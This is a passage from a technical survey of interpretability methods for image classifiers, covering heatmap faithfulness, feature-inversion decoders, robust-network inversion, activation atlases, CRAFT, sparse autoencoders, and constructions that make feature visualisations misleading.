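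Unfaithful heatmaps can also make a sound classifier look faulty. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might have concluded that the network had based its predictions on tissue outside the lungs.

Agreement with experts is more informative when there are other reasons to trust the heatmap, because poor overlap then reveals something about the classifier, such as a reliance on the background. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that a heatmap far from any plausible location can prompt a doctor to review the case, and that low agreement over a whole validation set can reveal a classifier that reaches high accuracy by using the context of a lesion instead of the lesion itself.

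## Stronger image priors and the limits of reconstruction, 2016 to 2026

A heatmap can fit an object neatly and still misrepresent what the network computed. As image priors improved, reconstructions became misleading in a similar way. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 prior only made reconstructions smoother, so its failures were easy to see. A modern image generator can turn almost any set of features into a sharp, believable photograph, even if the features retain very little of the original image. Viewers then can't tell from the picture alone which details came from the features and which came from the generator.

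### Training a decoder on features and realism

The decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2015 returned a blurred average of the photographs that fit the features. In 2016 they kept the decoder but changed what training rewarded. The new loss has three terms:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

- **L_img** is the squared pixel error of the earlier decoder.
- **L_feat** passes the reconstruction and the photograph through a comparator, usually AlexNet up to conv5, and adds up the squared differences between their features.
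- **L_adv** comes from a discriminator, a network that learns during the same training to tell reconstructions from photographs. If it gives a reconstruction the probability p of being a photograph, the decoder's loss is −log p.

They then removed terms to see what each contributed to reconstructions from fc6. The pixel term alone produced blurry images. Adding only the adversarial term made them sharp but with the wrong objects, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blur satisfied both terms. Removing only the adversarial term made the images very noisy. Without the pixel term, the images were still good apart from artefacts at the borders, but training was less stable.

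The full loss gave a compromise between the two earlier methods. At fc6, the pixel error was 55% and the feature error 48%, on the same scale as before. The reconstructions were closer to the photographs than those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, and matched the features better than those from a decoder trained on pixels alone. Encoding and decoding the new reconstructions several times barely changed them.

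The feature match is better partly because AlexNet supplied both the features to invert and, as the comparator, the features in the loss. With a comparator of the same design trained on unlabelled video, the feature error at fc6 was 57% and the pixel error 51%.

Distances between deep features have since become a common measure of how alike two images look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that these distances match people's judgments of similarity far better than pixel error or SSIM does. Later inversion studies use a calibrated version called LPIPS, in which lower values mean more similar images.

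The 2016 decoder still returned a single image for each set of features. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise to its input so that the output could vary, but the loss would not have rewarded variety because the training data contain only one photograph for each set of features.

### Diffusion decoders

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to photographs during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, so different starting noise leads to different images.

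In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) adapted an existing text-to-image diffusion model to invert features. They froze the model's weights and attached a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the model. The copy's outputs are added to those of the original. The ControlNet receives the last feature maps before pooling, which for a ResNet-50 form a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. The text prompt is the same for every photograph and specifies only a high-quality image.

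The training target remains noise prediction:

‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, φ)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the photograph, z_t the noisy version at step t, φ the features, and ε̂ the model's prediction of the noise. The features influence the result because they make the noise easier to predict. Unlike the 2016 loss, this objective does not compare the output's features with φ, so re-encoding the output tests a match that training did not directly optimise.

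Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs for each of three networks. The table gives the median cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded features, and how often the network's top class for the photograph was among its top five (or was its first choice) for the reconstruction. The last column shows how often the network recognised the correct class in images that the diffusion model made from the class name alone.

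| Network | Cosine similarity | Class agreement, top 5 (top 1) | Images from the class name, top 5 (top 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 89% (68%) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 92% (71%) |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 93% (72%) |

Class agreement is therefore weak evidence of a good inversion, because the generator reaches about the same level when given only the class, and a slightly higher level for the ResNet-50. Neukirch and colleagues also tested each set of reconstructions on the other two networks. For images made from ConvNeXt features, top-class agreement was 80% when SwinV2 classified them and 76% when ConvNeXt did. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but it also fits a generator that tends to produce typical examples of a class, which any good classifier would recognise.

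In a second version of the experiment, the decoder received only the average of each activation map. For the ResNet-50, the cosine similarity fell to 0.09 and top-1 agreement to 22%. Yet a ResNet-50 computes its class scores from these averages alone, so they contain everything needed to reproduce the class, and the decoder failed to use it. A poor reconstruction therefore does not prove that a layer has lost the missing information, because the decoder may be weak.

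Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the photographs down to colours and fine detail. Those from the ResNet-50 had the right layout but less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the networks' features, although the networks also took images of different sizes. For pictures in artistic styles unlike those of ImageNet, the ConvNeXt decoder recovered the content but changed the style more than it did for ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the prior fills in the style.

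The decoder can also show the effect of editing features. For photographs of indigo buntings, Neukirch and colleagues split the ConvNeXt features into three components and reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength. They decoded the original and edited features from the same starting noise, so that random variation between samples would not look like an effect of the edit. The median pixel differences over five pairs fell mainly on the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches and leaves, depending on the component.

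They also replaced part of one feature map with part of another and found that the picture changed mostly in the corresponding area. This is limited evidence that map positions correspond to the pixels below them, because their decoder enlarges the feature grid and processes it with a small convolutional network, which builds in some of that correspondence.

### Starting from what the features leave uncertain

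A diffusion decoder starts from noise unrelated to the features. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) instead chose a starting point based on the features. Their method works on latents, compressed versions of images from which a separate decoder can restore the pixels. One network predicts the average latent of the photographs with the given features. Another predicts the covariance, which describes how far those latents spread around the average and which values vary together. In the two-pixel example, the average is (2.5, 2.5), and the covariance would show that when one pixel is brighter, the other is darker.

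The program draws a starting latent z₀ from this distribution and moves it towards a realistic image by flow matching. In training, a straight path connects z₀ to the latent z₁ of the real photograph:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁

A network learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

‖v(z_t, t, φ, σ) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

where σ is the predicted uncertainty of each latent value. To make a picture, the program follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. A new draw of z₀ gives a new picture for the same features.

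Perera and colleagues trained the method and several rivals on the same 68,410 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 4,474 others. For the stochastic methods they drew five samples per photograph and averaged each measure. These are some of the results for ConvNeXt:

| Method | LPIPS (lower is closer) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatInv | 0.346 | 71.9 | 0.073 |
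| FIA-Flow, one step | 0.201 | 66.5 | 0.054 |
| Perera and colleagues | 0.171 | 68.3 | 0.052 |

FIA-Flow predicts a single starting latent from the features, then improves it without using them again. FeatInv scored highest for all five networks tested on MUSIQ, which rates image quality without comparing the image to the original. On LPIPS, which does make that comparison, FeatInv's images were about twice as far from the original photographs as FIA-Flow's. FeatInv's images look good partly because its generator can depart from the original.

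Further tests on ConvNeXt show that both the starting point and the guidance from the features matter. LPIPS was 0.197 when reconstruction started from ordinary noise, 0.262 when it started from the predicted average without any spread, and 0.212 when it used the full starting distribution but no features to guide the path.

Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features before inverting them, removing most of the fine detail but lowering the network's classification accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The reconstructions resembled the originals less closely, with LPIPS rising from 0.171 to 0.353. A segmentation model's results on the reconstructions also agreed much less with its results on the originals, with the score falling from 65.9 to 37.7. But the pictures as a group still looked realistic. Their FID, a measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from real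 photographs, rose from 4.2 to 10.3, not far above FeatInv's 8.7 with intact features. The realism of a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of how much of a particular photograph the features preserved.

Perera and colleagues study inversion for split inference, where a camera or phone computes features from a photograph and sends only the features to a server. Their results suggest that this gives little privacy, because the server can often recover a recognisable scene.

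### Separating the features from the prior

Re-encoding can reveal that a reconstruction contradicts the features, but a close match does not mean that every detail came from the features. In Perera and colleagues' comparison, Swin's reconstructions, with an LPIPS of 0.159, were closer to the photographs than ConvNeXt's, but their feature distance was 0.591, compared with 0.052 for ConvNeXt. Feature distances are hard to interpret without a baseline such as the usual distance between unrelated photographs, which Dosovitskiy and Brox provided.

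Drawing several samples helps to identify details that the features do not determine. If the sky is blue in one sample and grey in another, the decoder did not get its colour from the features. Agreement between samples is harder to interpret. All the samples may show green grass because the features contain green, or because nearly all the grass in the training photographs was green. Perera and colleagues' table gives averages over five samples, so it does not show how much the samples differ.

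A third control would train the same decoder on features from a network with random weights, much like the randomisation tests for heatmaps. However, He et al. found that the layers of a random network keep nearly all of an image, so this decoder might do very well. Comparing the two decoders would then show what training had removed from the features, but would not isolate the contribution of the prior. That would require giving the decoder uninformative features, or only the class name, as in Neukirch et al.'s baseline.

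The most direct check changes the photograph and keeps the decoder the same, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment with the recoloured apple.

### Different objects with identical class scores

A strong prior hides the strange images that share a photograph's features, but these images show which changes a network ignores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how to construct them exactly in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their classifier F maps an image of d numbers to d outputs and can be inverted exactly. The first 1,000 outputs, z_s, are the ImageNet class scores, and the classification does not depend on the rest, z_n.

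For a new image, they take the class scores of one photograph and the unused numbers of another and run the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from photograph A, z_n from photograph B)

The result has exactly the same 1,000 class scores as A, but it looks like B. By choosing B, Jacobsen and colleagues could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores. The network was about as accurate as standard classifiers, with a top-1 error of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. A gradient search on a ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, produced similar pairs of images with nearly equal scores.

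The usual training loss helps to explain this. Suppose that either the stripes or the body shape is enough to recognise a zebra in the training photographs. Once the scores reflect the stripes, adding the shape brings little further reward, so evidence about shape can remain in z_n. In terms of information about the label y,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The left side is all the information the image contains about the label. Ordinary training is meant to increase only I(y; z_s). Jacobsen and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to read the label from z_n while training the main network to prevent this. They proved that if the main network succeeds completely, the scores keep all the label information under certain changes to the images, given some assumptions about those changes.

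High accuracy does not rule out the problem. In an artificial task, a network classified points in 100-dimensional space by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions.

Jacobsen and colleagues make their images by combining parts of two codes. These combinations would follow the distribution of real photographs only if the two parts were statistically independent. The images therefore don't contradict Dosovitskiy and Brox, who recovered colour and position from class scores but relied on the input being an ordinary photograph.

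Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied a related mismatch in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations in a network as a natural image. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. People often could not recognise the networks' metamers. By contrast, people can recognise an object in Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures, but it is the wrong one.

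### Inverting robust networks

The training method can make a network's matching images more recognisable. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary ResNet-50s with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

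min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss_θ(x + δ, y) ]

At each step, a program searches for the change to the image within the limit ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

To invert a network, Engstrom and colleagues started from one photograph, x₁, and changed its pixels to match the features of another, x₂:

min_δ ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

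R(x) stands for the activations of the layer before the class scores. The search used no image prior. With the ordinary network, the result had nearly the same activations as x₂ but often still looked like x₁. With the robust network, it resembled x₂ in its main visual features, whichever photograph the search started from. This also worked for photographs of categories absent from training and for structured random patterns.

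Adversarial training directly discourages large effects from changes smaller than ε. To test whether this alone explained the result, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from x₁. The search could match x₂'s features closely in the ordinary network without going far, but in the robust network a close match required changes much larger than ε. The effect of training therefore extended well beyond the range it had covered. Most of their other evidence consists of example pictures.

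The search uses no natural-image prior, so the recognisable content must come from the robust network's features and gradients. This makes the result more informative about the network than an equally clear picture from a diffusion decoder. But robust retraining usually reduces accuracy by some amount and may change the evidence the classifier uses, so inverting a robust ResNet-50 is no substitute for inverting the original. Similarly, a heatmap from a network rebuilt for CAM explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

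### Comparing encoders and editing colours

Some recent work returns to plain decoders trained on pixel error, because a weaker prior makes comparisons between networks easier. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compares SigLIP and SigLIP2, two vision transformers with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and reproduce its own features from altered views.

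The study trained the same kind of decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs and used CLIP and SigLIP2 to measure how similar each reconstruction was to its original. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four image sizes tested, with p < 0.01 in every comparison. The likely reason is SigLIP2's additional training tasks, although it also learned from captions in many languages, while SigLIP learned only from English ones. Reconstructions also improved with image size. At every size, the features contain as many numbers as the image has colour values, so a higher ratio of features to pixels does not explain this improvement.

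The decoders also made it possible to see whether simple changes in feature space correspond to simple changes in colour. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue exchanged, the study fitted a matrix Q that turns the features f at each position of a photograph into those of its copy:

f* = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition preserves the length of the features. The second is there because swapping red and blue twice restores the original. Q reverses the features along some directions and leaves them unchanged along others. The colour swap does the same to a single pixel. It leaves green and the sum of red and blue unchanged, and flips the sign of the difference between red and blue.

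Decoding Qf for new photographs gave almost the same pictures as encoding and decoding the colour-swapped photographs. A matrix fitted without the two conditions still had eigenvalues mostly near 1 and −1, so the conditions had not created the pattern. A second matrix reduced blue by a tenth, and applying it repeatedly removed more and more blue. A third matrix, fitted to pairs of greyscale and colour photographs, coloured skin, grass and sky plausibly. It worked best for things with a predictable colour, which suggests that the features of a greyscale picture carry information about what colour an object should be.

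The decoder was not trained on edited features, so some of them may fall outside the range it learned to decode. The experiments show how the encoder arranges colour information, but they do not show whether any later task depends on it.

### Recoverability as a definition

*Readout Representation* goes further and makes recovery the definition of a neural code. Usually, a pattern of activations represents the image that caused it. Under the new definition, features h represent a signal s if a chosen readout procedure π recovers s from them:

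H_s = { h : π(h) = s }

Everything in the set H_s represents the same signal. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, their brain activity represents a snake as far as that report is concerned, which under this framework is a misrepresentation of the rope. The framework is also meant to cover dreams, where there is no external image to represent.

They define the representation size of a network at an image x as the largest disturbance of the features from which inversion can still recover x. In their tests on 64 images, recovery from noisy features in the lower layers of VGG-19 remained accurate up to a correlation distance of 0.7. At that distance, the correlation between the original and disturbed features is only 0.3, and the noise has about ten times the variance of the original features.

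Recovery is possible because the layers are highly redundant. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the layer conv3_1 of VGG-19 has 802,816 values, while the image has 150,528. Small changes to the image can therefore move the features in at most 150,528 independent directions, and most random noise lies outside them. That part of the noise has little effect on the search. This redundancy is compatible with Jacobsen and colleagues' results, because they chose their changes to an image to keep the scores the same, whereas the noise here is random.

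Correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, especially in the later layers, but this comparison used only eight of each. Images of pure noise had a size of zero in every layer. According to the study, this suggests that the size depends on how well the network has learned a kind of image. The zeros could also come from the image prior, which suppresses fine irregular patterns and might prevent the search from recovering noise. The main results for photographs held without that prior.

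The definition makes the role of the readout explicit, but its dependence on the readout is also a weakness. If π is a powerful generator, it may produce correctly green grass from features that contain no colour, and the features would then count as representing green grass. The definition is more informative about a network when the readout adds little knowledge of its own.

### Tracing features back through the original computation

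*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* argues against searching for a matching image at all, because many images can match and the starting point and prior determine which one the search returns. In a test on ResNet-18, searches from noise produced images whose features closely matched the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.958. But the images' pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to those of the source photograph, and results from different starting points had a similarity of 0.101 to each other.

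The proposed alternative aims to identify what a set of features corresponds to in the computation that produced it, so it needs the original photograph as well as the features. The program runs the photograph through the network and records how each layer responds to small changes in the input it received. It then works backwards from the selected features, estimating the activations of one earlier layer or block at a time until it reaches the network's input.

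Backpropagation can carry a layer's output back to its input, but the resulting values are wrong. If a layer multiplies its input by 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 3. Backpropagating that output multiplies it by 3 again and gives 9 instead of 1. The method therefore fits a correction, here a factor of 1/9, by ridge regression on a few thousand calibration images. In a real network, the correction is a matrix that mixes channels, with a separate matrix for each spatial frequency.

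One correction cannot suit every photograph if the layer's response varies. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1 for half the images and by 3 for the other half. If the input is 1, sending the output back through the layer gives 1 or 9. The best common factor for correcting these values is about 0.12, which gives estimates of 0.12 and 1.10. The method then runs these estimates forward, sends their differences from the known outputs back through the layer, and fits a second correction. Both estimates become 0.61, which reduces the total squared error from 0.78 to 0.30 but makes the second estimate worse. In the paper's experiments, the second correction also improved the final result for every vision network tested, but not the estimate at every layer. It raised the similarity between the output and the photograph from 0.90 to 0.94 for ResNet-18, and from 0.31 to 0.70 for ViT-B/32.

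Once fitted, the corrections work for new photographs and for any selected channels, without another search. Producing an output took about 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for a search. The corrections for ConvNeXt-B take up 15.5 gibibytes, and any change to the network's weights requires a new calibration.

The larger drawback is that the output can no longer be used to test what the features contain. The paper's most important control combined the features of photograph A with the recorded layer responses for photograph B. On ResNet-18, the output had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. The responses include which ReLUs were active and the positions of the max-pooling maxima, so they contain much information about B. Mahendran and Vedaldi had raised the same objection to deconvolutional networks.

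The paper's definition allows this, and the paper doesn't treat similarity to the photograph as proof of a correct inversion. It notes that the method does more than copy the input, because features of zero give a blank output and different channels give different pictures, with an average similarity of 0.497 on ResNet-18. These controls show that the selected features influence the output, but not that a visible ear or wing came from the features instead of the recorded responses.

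The study tested whether the features affect the network's decisions by changing the features directly. It used 16 correctly classified bird photographs for each of three networks and ranked channels by activation times gradient, an estimate of their contribution to the predicted class's lead. It then replaced groups of 1 to 16 top-ranked channels with their average activations. This reduced the lead more than replacing random groups did in all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size, which is good evidence that the selected channels matter to the prediction. But neither the ranking nor the replacement used the pictures of what these channels detect, so the experiment cannot confirm that those pictures are correct.

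## Joining heatmaps to pictures of features, 2018 to 2026

When Zhou and colleagues introduced CAM, they criticised feature inversion for showing what a layer preserves "without highlighting the relative importance of this information". The criticism is fair, but CAM does not identify the features that make a region of its heatmap bright. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried to address both limitations with explanations that show a feature, its location in the photograph and its effect on the output.

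### Guided feature inversion

The most literal combination came from Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*. They searched for a mask instead of an image. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of the photograph x. Where it is 1 the photograph stays visible, and where it is 0 a blurred copy p takes its place:

Φ(m) = x ∘ m + p ∘ (1 − m)

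The mask has the same form as a class activation map. It is a weighted sum of the deep maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged:

m = Σₖ ωₖ Aₖ(x), with ωₖ ≥ 0

For VGG-19, the search therefore adjusts 512 channel weights instead of the 50,176 values of a full-size mask. Its first stage takes ten steps and looks for the weights that minimise

‖φ(Φ(m)) − φ(x)‖² + γ Σₖ ωₖ

where φ is the last pooling layer. The first term is the feature distance from ordinary inversion. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that only regions that matter to the features stay visible. The class plays no part yet, and for a photograph of an elephant and a zebra the mask covered both animals.

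The class enters in a second stage of 70 steps, which minimises

−P_c(Φ(m)) + λ P_c(Φ(1 − m)) + δ Σₖ ωₖ

The first term rewards a mask that leaves enough of the picture for the network to recognise class c. The second term penalises evidence for c left outside the mask. VGG-19 gave "African elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%, yet the second stage produced a correctly placed mask for each.

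The second objective does not include the inversion error, so inversion supplies only the starting weights. The final heatmap is close to Opti-CAM's, so it probably also marks some regions that the network does not use. Because the rescaling always sets the highest value to 1, a mask for an absent class would still leave some region fully visible.

On the ImageNet validation images, boxes drawn from the masks had a localisation error of 38.2%, compared with 48.1% for CAM and 41.7% for saliency maps. But Du and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper, and their own result depended heavily on the layer. Building the mask from the convolutional layer just before the one they chose raised the error to 49.2%. In a second test, they checked whether the brightest point fell on an object of the right class. Their method scored 54.7%, no better than Grad-CAM at 55.0%, while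 always choosing the centre of the picture scored 48.3%. The optimisation took about eight seconds per photograph. Its result is still a heatmap, with no picture of the feature behind a bright region.

### Pictures of a channel or a direction

Feature visualisation provides such pictures. It searches for an image that excites a chosen unit, or any direction v in activation space, as strongly as possible:

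x* = argmaxₓ φ(x) · v

Feature inversion aims to match every value in a layer, while feature visualisation maximises the response along one direction and leaves the rest unconstrained. Simonyan and colleagues' class images and the synthetic images in Yosinski and colleagues' viewer were early examples of feature visualisation.

Plain gradient ascent tends to produce noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes two common remedies. One is to adjust the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, which makes it easier to suppress fine noise. The other is to randomly crop the image or add noise to it before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep getting stronger. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) traces this work back to DeepDream, a 2015 program that turned photographs into psychedelic images by exaggerating whatever a network responded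 to.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) attached pictures of features to the activations of a particular photograph. For one position in a layer, a "semantic dictionary" lists the channels in order of activation, each with its own picture. In an example described in VITALab's (2018) summary of the article, a network given a labrador detects floppy ears, and the display shows how this affects the classification. Pictures can also show features that have no name, such as Olah and colleagues' example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

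A dictionary of hundreds of channels for every position is too much to read, and it handles distributed features badly. Olah and colleagues therefore also made one picture per position, using the whole list of activations h(i, j) at that position as the direction v, and arranged the pictures in a grid laid out like the photograph. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), Olah and colleagues estimated each position's effect on a class score by multiplying activations by their slopes and adding up the products, as HiResCAM later did. However, each picture blends everything active at its position, and if a cell covers both fur and a collar, its single estimated effect does not show which of them raised the score.

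### Activation atlases

A grid of pictures describes only one photograph, so Carter and colleagues made an overview of a whole layer. They ran a million ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet and kept the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a plane with UMAP, a program that places similar lists of numbers close together. They divided the plane into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of the average. Each cell also has an average attribution for every class.

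For these pictures they changed the usual objective to

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The dot product alone can grow because h gets longer, even if h points in a somewhat different direction from v. The cosine factor lowers the score when the directions differ.

In a middle layer, the atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, legs on various kinds of ground, water, printed text, people and fruit. When Carter and colleagues filtered it by class, the cells that support "fireboat" in that part of the network showed windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water background helps separate the two classes.

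Among the cells that favour "great white shark" over "grey whale", one resembled the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that the network might use the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In a test, pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the top class to the intended one in about 2 of 5 images, or 1 in 2 when the researchers could pick the best corner and size. They used patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the picture. Pictures of unrelated objects would have been a stricter control, because noise differs from a baseball in many ways besides the stitching. The result is still better evidence than a plausible-looking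 picture, because the atlas led to an intervention that often worked. The researchers say that not every comparison reveals a usable patch, and they tested only one network.

An atlas discards the positions of activations within each photograph, and its layout depends on the UMAP settings and the cell size. It also averages activations without separating the simpler elements that make them up. Carter and colleagues noted this loss of structure and suspected that matrix factorisation might recover some of it.

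### Separating two mixed features

Suppose fur adds 2 to channel 1 and 1 to channel 2 wherever it occurs, and a wheel adds 1 to channel 1 and 2 to channel 2. The first two grids below are the activation maps, and the last two show the amounts of fur and wheel at each position.

```
channel 1    channel 2    fur       wheel
4  3         2  3         2  1      0  1
0  1         0  2         0  0      0  1
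```

Both channels respond in the same three places, so neither map can be read as "fur" or "wheel". But if the two directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are known, two equations give the amounts at every position:

fur = (2a₁ − a₂)/3, wheel = (2a₂ − a₁)/3

At the bottom right, for example, fur is (2 × 1 − 2)/3 = 0 and wheel is (2 × 2 − 1)/3 = 1. Solving the equations at every position gives each direction its own map, just as each channel has one.

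The change of basis also splits a class heatmap into one map per feature. If the head gives the channels weights of 1 and −1 for "dog", one unit of fur changes the class map by 2 − 1 = 1 and one unit of wheel by 1 − 2 = −1. The class activation map is the fur map minus the wheel map, or [[2, 0], [0, −1]]. The separate maps show that the top right corner is zero because fur supports the class there and a wheel counts against it by the same amount. In the class map alone, this looks the same as an absence of evidence.

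In practice, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Net2Vec learned its combinations of channels from outlines that people had labelled, while later methods look for directions without labels.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find the directions by factorising activations. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut these images into crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size and average the activation maps of a deep layer. This gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as

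A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W is a direction, called a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. There are far fewer concepts than channels. No amount can be negative, so concepts cannot cancel one another. The crops with the largest amounts of a concept, which are pieces of real photographs, serve as pictures of it.

A concept may still look like a jumble, because the last layers merge features that belong to the same class. In that case, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

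To find a concept in a new photograph, the method keeps W fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the photograph's activations. It also calculates how these amounts change with the activations, so it can apply Grad-CAM to a concept instead of a class. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, each with its own heatmap.

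Fel and colleagues' most striking example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks part of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts were ones they named "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants to clear snow, which may be why the network associated them with shovels. The names are people's interpretations of a row of image crops. A direct test would be to change the astronaut's trousers and see whether the score for "shovel" fell.

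### Sparse autoencoders

Two equations cannot determine three unknown amounts, so a layer in superposition, with more features than channels, needs a further assumption. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are present at any one position. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z, and a decoder tries to restore h from it:

z = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + d

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, and the simplest version holds the columns of D at length 1. Column i of D is a direction, and the values of zᵢ across the positions of a photograph form that direction's map. Colin and colleagues used such features in their comparison of transformers.

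The fur-and-wheel example shows what the penalty on z does. With the two channels themselves as directions, the amounts in the four positions add up to 15. With the fur and wheel directions, scaled to length 1, they add up to 5√5, or about 11.2. Both choices restore the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The same penalty can also produce unwanted directions. The top right position has one unit of each feature, so its amounts add up to 2√5 ≈ 4.5 with the fur and wheel directions. If the autoencoder adds a third direction for "fur and wheel together", the amount is only 3√2 ≈ 4.2. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by learning the combination as a separate feature.

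### Stability, readability and use

Non-negative factorisation may return different directions on different runs, and a direction that changes between runs tells us little about the network. In the example, it can return either the fur and wheel directions or the two channels unchanged, because both pairs reproduce every activation with non-negative amounts. The result may depend on the starting point. Real layers have many more crops and channels than concepts, which narrows the possible solutions but may still leave more than one. A sparse autoencoder's extra directions allow similar variation.

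The evidence on readability is better. Fel and colleagues had participants study images with a classifier's outputs and an explanation, then predict the classifier's outputs for new images. CRAFT was significantly more useful than earlier methods in two of the three scenarios. Participants also found sub-concepts more coherent than the concepts they came from.

Whether the network uses a direction is a separate matter, since neither factorisation nor a sparse autoencoder takes the head into account. The simplest test is to remove a concept and recompute the score. Subtracting the fur from every position in the example lowers the average of the class map from 0.25 to −0.5. Fel and colleagues instead use the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis:

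Tᵢ = E[ Var(S | all concepts except i) ] / Var(S)

This is the share of the variation in the score S that remains, on average, when only concept i varies. They chose it because gradients get noisier the further a layer is from the output, and they found it more faithful to the network than earlier measures of concept importance. The index has no sign, so if fur and wheel vary independently and by the same amount, each has an index of ½, even though fur supports "dog" and wheel counts against it.

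Tests of this kind, and the interventions that accompany *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, use the activations without examining the pictures, so a direction can pass all of them even if its picture is misleading.

### Pictures unrelated to normal processing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how badly a picture can mislead. They built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. The construction uses an existing doughnut unit D, an existing feather unit F and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images:

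B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F + kE − k), A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. With k = 100 and some made-up activations, the circuit gives these values:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic feather | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
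| Synthetic doughnut | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A search that starts from noise passes only through synthetic images, so it finds only doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet and could swap the visualisations at will, or make them show the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time.

A second method needs no classifier. It gives each unit an extra component that is inactive for all natural images and responds only to the much higher activations that visualisations reach. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

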